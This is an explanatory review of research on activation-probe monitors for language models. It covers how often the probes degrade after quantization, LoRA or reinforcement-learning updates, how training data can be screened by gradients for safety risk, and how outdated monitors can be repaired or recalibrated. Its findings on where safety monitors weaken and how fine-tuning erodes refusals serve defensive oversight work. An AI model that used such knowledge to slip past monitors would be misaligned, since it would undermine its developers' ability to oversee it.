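Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two chat models and applied them unchanged to updated versions. The main measure was AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance. Quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision, reduced the AUC by 0.05 or more in about 2% of tests. LoRA fine-tuning did so in 43% of tests, and QLoRA, which trains LoRA matrices on top of a quantized model, did so in 54%. About one in seven probes fell below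 an AUC of 0.70 on the fine-tuned models, and Duan treats probes below that level as unusable.

The fine-tuning figures come from 1,680 tests but only eight distinct sets of trained adapters, because most of the tests vary the layer, the monitor or the probe's training sample. Other fine-tuning data could give quite different rates.

The results also depended strongly on what the probe was meant to detect. The table combines quantized and fine-tuned models.

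| Probe for | AUC before the update | Median change in AUC | Median change in detection at 1% false alarms | Share with a large drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | −6.7 points | 57.1% |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | −0.024 | −10.0 points | 35.9% |
| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | −0.014 | −11.7 points | 21.0% |
| Unsafe requests among safe ones that sound alarming | 0.993 | −0.005 | −3.3 points | 7.9% |

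A monitor that has to keep false alarms rare can get much worse even when its AUC falls only slightly. The typical probe for high-stakes situations had an AUC drop of 0.014, but its detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by almost 12 percentage points.

Other probes still work well after fine-tuning. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) tested probes trained on four base models on two successors of each: the developer's chat model and a reasoning model fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples prepared with DeepSeek-R1. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe prompt rotated by 17° to 35°, but the probes' AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. On prompts from a different source, it changed by −0.015 to +0.053.

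A simple model explains why the rotation did so little damage. If safe and unsafe prompts form two round clouds of activations, a probe that is 30° off the best direction keeps cos 30°, or 87%, of the separation. That would lower an AUC of 0.93 only to 0.90. The probes on the reasoning models kept slightly more of the separation, 88% to 98%, probably because part of the rotation was in directions that the probes do not use.

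The thresholds carried over less well than the rankings. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless but alarming-sounding prompts on the base models and 38% to 68% on the reasoning models. Changing the prompts caused a bigger problem than changing the models, since a threshold that caught 90% of unsafe prompts in the original test set caught only 19% to 34% of toxic prompts from the other source.

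These results conflict with Duan's less than they appear to, because Tsatsos trained the probes on XSTest, a set of unsafe prompts and similarly worded safe ones, which Duan also used for the most stable of the four monitors. Tsatsos also chose the best layer for each probe, while Duan averaged over six fixed layers. Good transfer on XSTest is therefore weak evidence that a probe for personal information will still work after fine-tuning.

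Reinforcement learning can also make a probe outdated. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) tested probes that identify which task belongs to which item in a list. During reinforcement learning on code, the accuracy of a frozen probe fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while a probe refitted on the new activations reached 0.792, recovering only about half of the drop. However, Tsatsos found reinforcement-learning checkpoints whose activations had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with those of the base model, so the effect probably varies a lot between runs.

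Even large changes in the weights don't always make a probe useless. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) reports that a probe trained at step 200,000 of pretraining kept an AUC of about 0.75 on the final model. However, the probe predicted performance on ordinary tasks, not safety.

Fine-tuning can also change the correct labels for monitors of a model's behaviour. Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, moved probes between different models, using 600 unlabelled sentences to line up their activations. Probes for properties of the prompt typically kept 94% to 99.5% of their above-chance AUC. Probes for sycophancy, which predict whether the model will change its answer to match the user's opinion, fell from 0.82 to 0.62. On prompts where the user's opinion contradicted the model's answer, a simpler type of probe also lost accuracy,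 and almost all of that loss occurred because the two models behaved differently. Realigning the features can't fix that kind of error, so the developer has to label the new model's behaviour.

### Screening training data by its gradients

Developers can also use gradients before fine-tuning, to remove examples that might damage safety. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, compute a risk score for each training example in three steps:

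1. Fine-tune one copy of the model on harmful answers and another on safety preferences. The resulting weight changes give a "danger" direction and a "safety" direction.
2. For each weight matrix, compute the update that one training step on the example would cause.
3. Subtract the update's cosine with the safety direction from its cosine with the danger direction, and add up the results over all the matrices.

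If a matrix's update has a cosine of 0.8 with the danger direction and 0.6 with the safety direction, that matrix contributes 0.2 to the score. The danger direction is a task vector, so in a linearized model trained by plain gradient descent, the score is a form of gradient similarity to the harmful examples.

To test the score, the researchers used it to divide ordinary instruction data into five groups of 1,000 examples, then fine-tuned a separate model on each group. With Qwen3-8B and the Dolly dataset, the model trained on the riskiest group gave unsafe answers to 71.3% of harmful requests. The rates for the other groups, from higher to lower predicted risk, were 29.5%, 10.2%, 7.3% and 2.6%. The score ordered the groups correctly in 10 of 12 comparisons across three models and two datasets. None of the other methods they tested did so in more than one of six.

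The score depends on the weights at which the developer computes the gradients. Wang, Zhang and colleagues chose weights where small changes had a large effect on safety, including some from partway through a fine-tuning run. When they chose less sensitive weights, the group the score ranked riskiest produced unsafe answers to 38.4% of requests instead of 71.3%. This is evidence against computing gradients at whatever checkpoint is convenient.

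The ranking nevertheless transferred between models. Scores computed on Qwen3-8B put the five groups in the correct order for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but even the group ranked safest led to unsafe answers to 28.0% of requests, compared with 4.7% when the scores were computed on Llama itself. An outdated score, or one from another model, may therefore be good enough to remove the worst examples but not to certify that the rest are safe.

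Guo and colleagues ran a harder test by updating all the weights at a fairly high learning rate. They fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 harmless instructions, chosen either at random or by using gradients to find those that conflicted least with safety. For the gradient-based selection, they either measured gradient similarity to harmful examples or looked for examples with outlying gradients. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that got unsafe answers.

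| Starting model | Random | Least similar to harmful examples | Least outlying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released chat model | 76.2 | 52.7 | 66.7 |
| With 256 extra safety examples | 83.0 | 54.2 | 61.8 |
| With about 10,000 extra safety examples | 63.4 | 54.6 | 70.6 |

Before fine-tuning, the released model gave unsafe answers to 6.2% of these requests, and the other two models gave none. Choosing examples by their similarity to harmful ones reduced the damage, in one case from 83.0% to 54.2%, but did not keep the models safe. In another case, the least outlying examples did more damage than random ones.

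The difference in training probably explains part of the contrast with the risk score's results. Wang, Zhang and colleagues mostly used LoRA. In Guo and colleagues' 100-example runs, LoRA caused much less damage than full fine-tuning. When Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested full fine-tuning, their learning rate was a tenth of Guo and colleagues', and even the riskiest group produced only 10.7% unsafe answers.

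Scores computed before fine-tuning also cannot capture how gradients change during it. Guo and colleagues found that after fine-tuning on 100 examples, the largest curvature of the refusal loss in one last-layer matrix had grown 11.2-fold, compared with only 1.2-fold for science questions. They interpret this as damage to the part of the network that turns recognition of harm into refusal. But their measure uses the squared gradient of the refusal's log-probability, which grows as refusals become less likely, even if the kernel stays fixed. If there were only two possible tokens, a fall in the probability of refusing from 99% to 96.7% would increase it 11-fold. However, the curvature fell in the middle layers, which a drop in the probability of refusing would not explain by itself, so the gradients probably changed as well.

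Another weakness is that these methods score each example separately and assume that a dataset's effect is the sum of its examples' effects. Examples that do little on their own could still have a large effect in combination, so a low score for every example does not guarantee that the whole dataset is safe. Developers also need to test the model after training on the complete dataset.

### Repairing a monitor

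The most direct repair is to recompute the reference examples' activations on the updated model. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) presents a monitor designed for this. It measures the angles between an input's activations and those of 300 to 600 reference examples, then applies a linear probe to the angles. For a new model, the developer runs the reference examples through that model once and keeps the probe's weights.

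This method kept at least 85% of the above-chance AUC on average when transferred between entirely different models, but some losses were large. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that often attract false answers, the AUC fell from 89.1% to 72.5%. On BeaverTails, where the monitor had to recognise the model's own unsafe responses, it fell from 94.9% to 86.4% even after the researchers selected the most transferable probe. Bakker and Louizos also report that their monitor degraded less than ordinary probes when a single model was updated.

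A developer who still has the old model can instead map the new activations back to the old ones. Duan fitted such a map on unlabelled prompts and then reused the original probes. This repaired all 111 outdated probes, where Duan counted a probe as repaired if it recovered at least half of its lost AUC or returned to above 0.70. The typical probe recovered much more than this lenient standard required. The probes for personal information returned to an AUC between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update.

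The map should not be too flexible. Alpman and Altun found that more flexible maps matched the activations of neutral sentences better than a simple rotation did, but probes transferred with them were less accurate. The flexible maps shrank some directions much more than others and distorted the directions the probes use. The simplest probes, which use only the difference between the two classes' average activations, transferred best. This fits the validity condition, since probes that rely on small differences need large weights, which amplify any change in the features.

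Recalibrating the threshold takes less work but fixes fewer problems. Suppose harmless inputs have normally distributed scores and the threshold gives a false-alarm rate of 1%. If fine-tuning raises all their scores by half a standard deviation, the rate rises to 3.4%. Raising the threshold by the same amount brings the rate back to 1%, but it does not restore the monitor's ability to tell harmful inputs from harmless ones if fine-tuning has reduced it.

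To recalibrate, the developer needs harmless inputs that resemble the monitor's actual traffic. Alpman and Altun found that a threshold set on unrelated harmless prompts led to too many false alarms on safe prompts with alarming wording. The sample also needs to be large, because with 1,000 harmless inputs and a true false-alarm rate of 1%, the measured rate could easily be from 0.4% to 1.6%.

Tracking drift can help a developer decide when to do this work, but general measures of drift are poor indicators that a monitor has degraded. Tsatsos found no clear relation between the rotation of the safety direction and the change in a probe's AUC. A better check is to run a fixed set of labelled prompts after every update and compare the change in each prompt's score with its distance from the threshold. Duan also predicted which probes would degrade, using information available before the update,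 such as the layer, the type of update and the monitor's original accuracy. The predicted and actual losses had a rank correlation of about 0.7. Duan recommends using the predictions to choose which monitors to check first, not to replace the checks.

A developer can also try to prevent the drift by limiting how far fine-tuning moves the model. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri penalize changes in activations along the refusal directions, but not along other directions. Over the same 1,000 checkpoints, alignment then fell only from 0.91 to 0.84, and attack success rose from 7% to 12%, compared with 41% without the penalty. When they fine-tuned the model on school mathematics problems, attack success on one benchmark was 3.5%, compared with 36% for ordinary LoRA, and accuracy on the problems fell from 81.0% to 79.3%. The penalty protects only the directions the developer identified beforehand, so it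 does not ensure that a monitor for something else stays valid.

LoRA alone is a weaker safeguard. In Guo and colleagues' tests on the Llama model with the most safety training, LoRA kept unsafe answers to 11.0% after 100 harmless examples, but the rate reached 31.2% after 5,000. Most of the outdated probes in Duan's tests were also on models fine-tuned with LoRA, so training only a small number of weights does not stop a monitor's features from changing.
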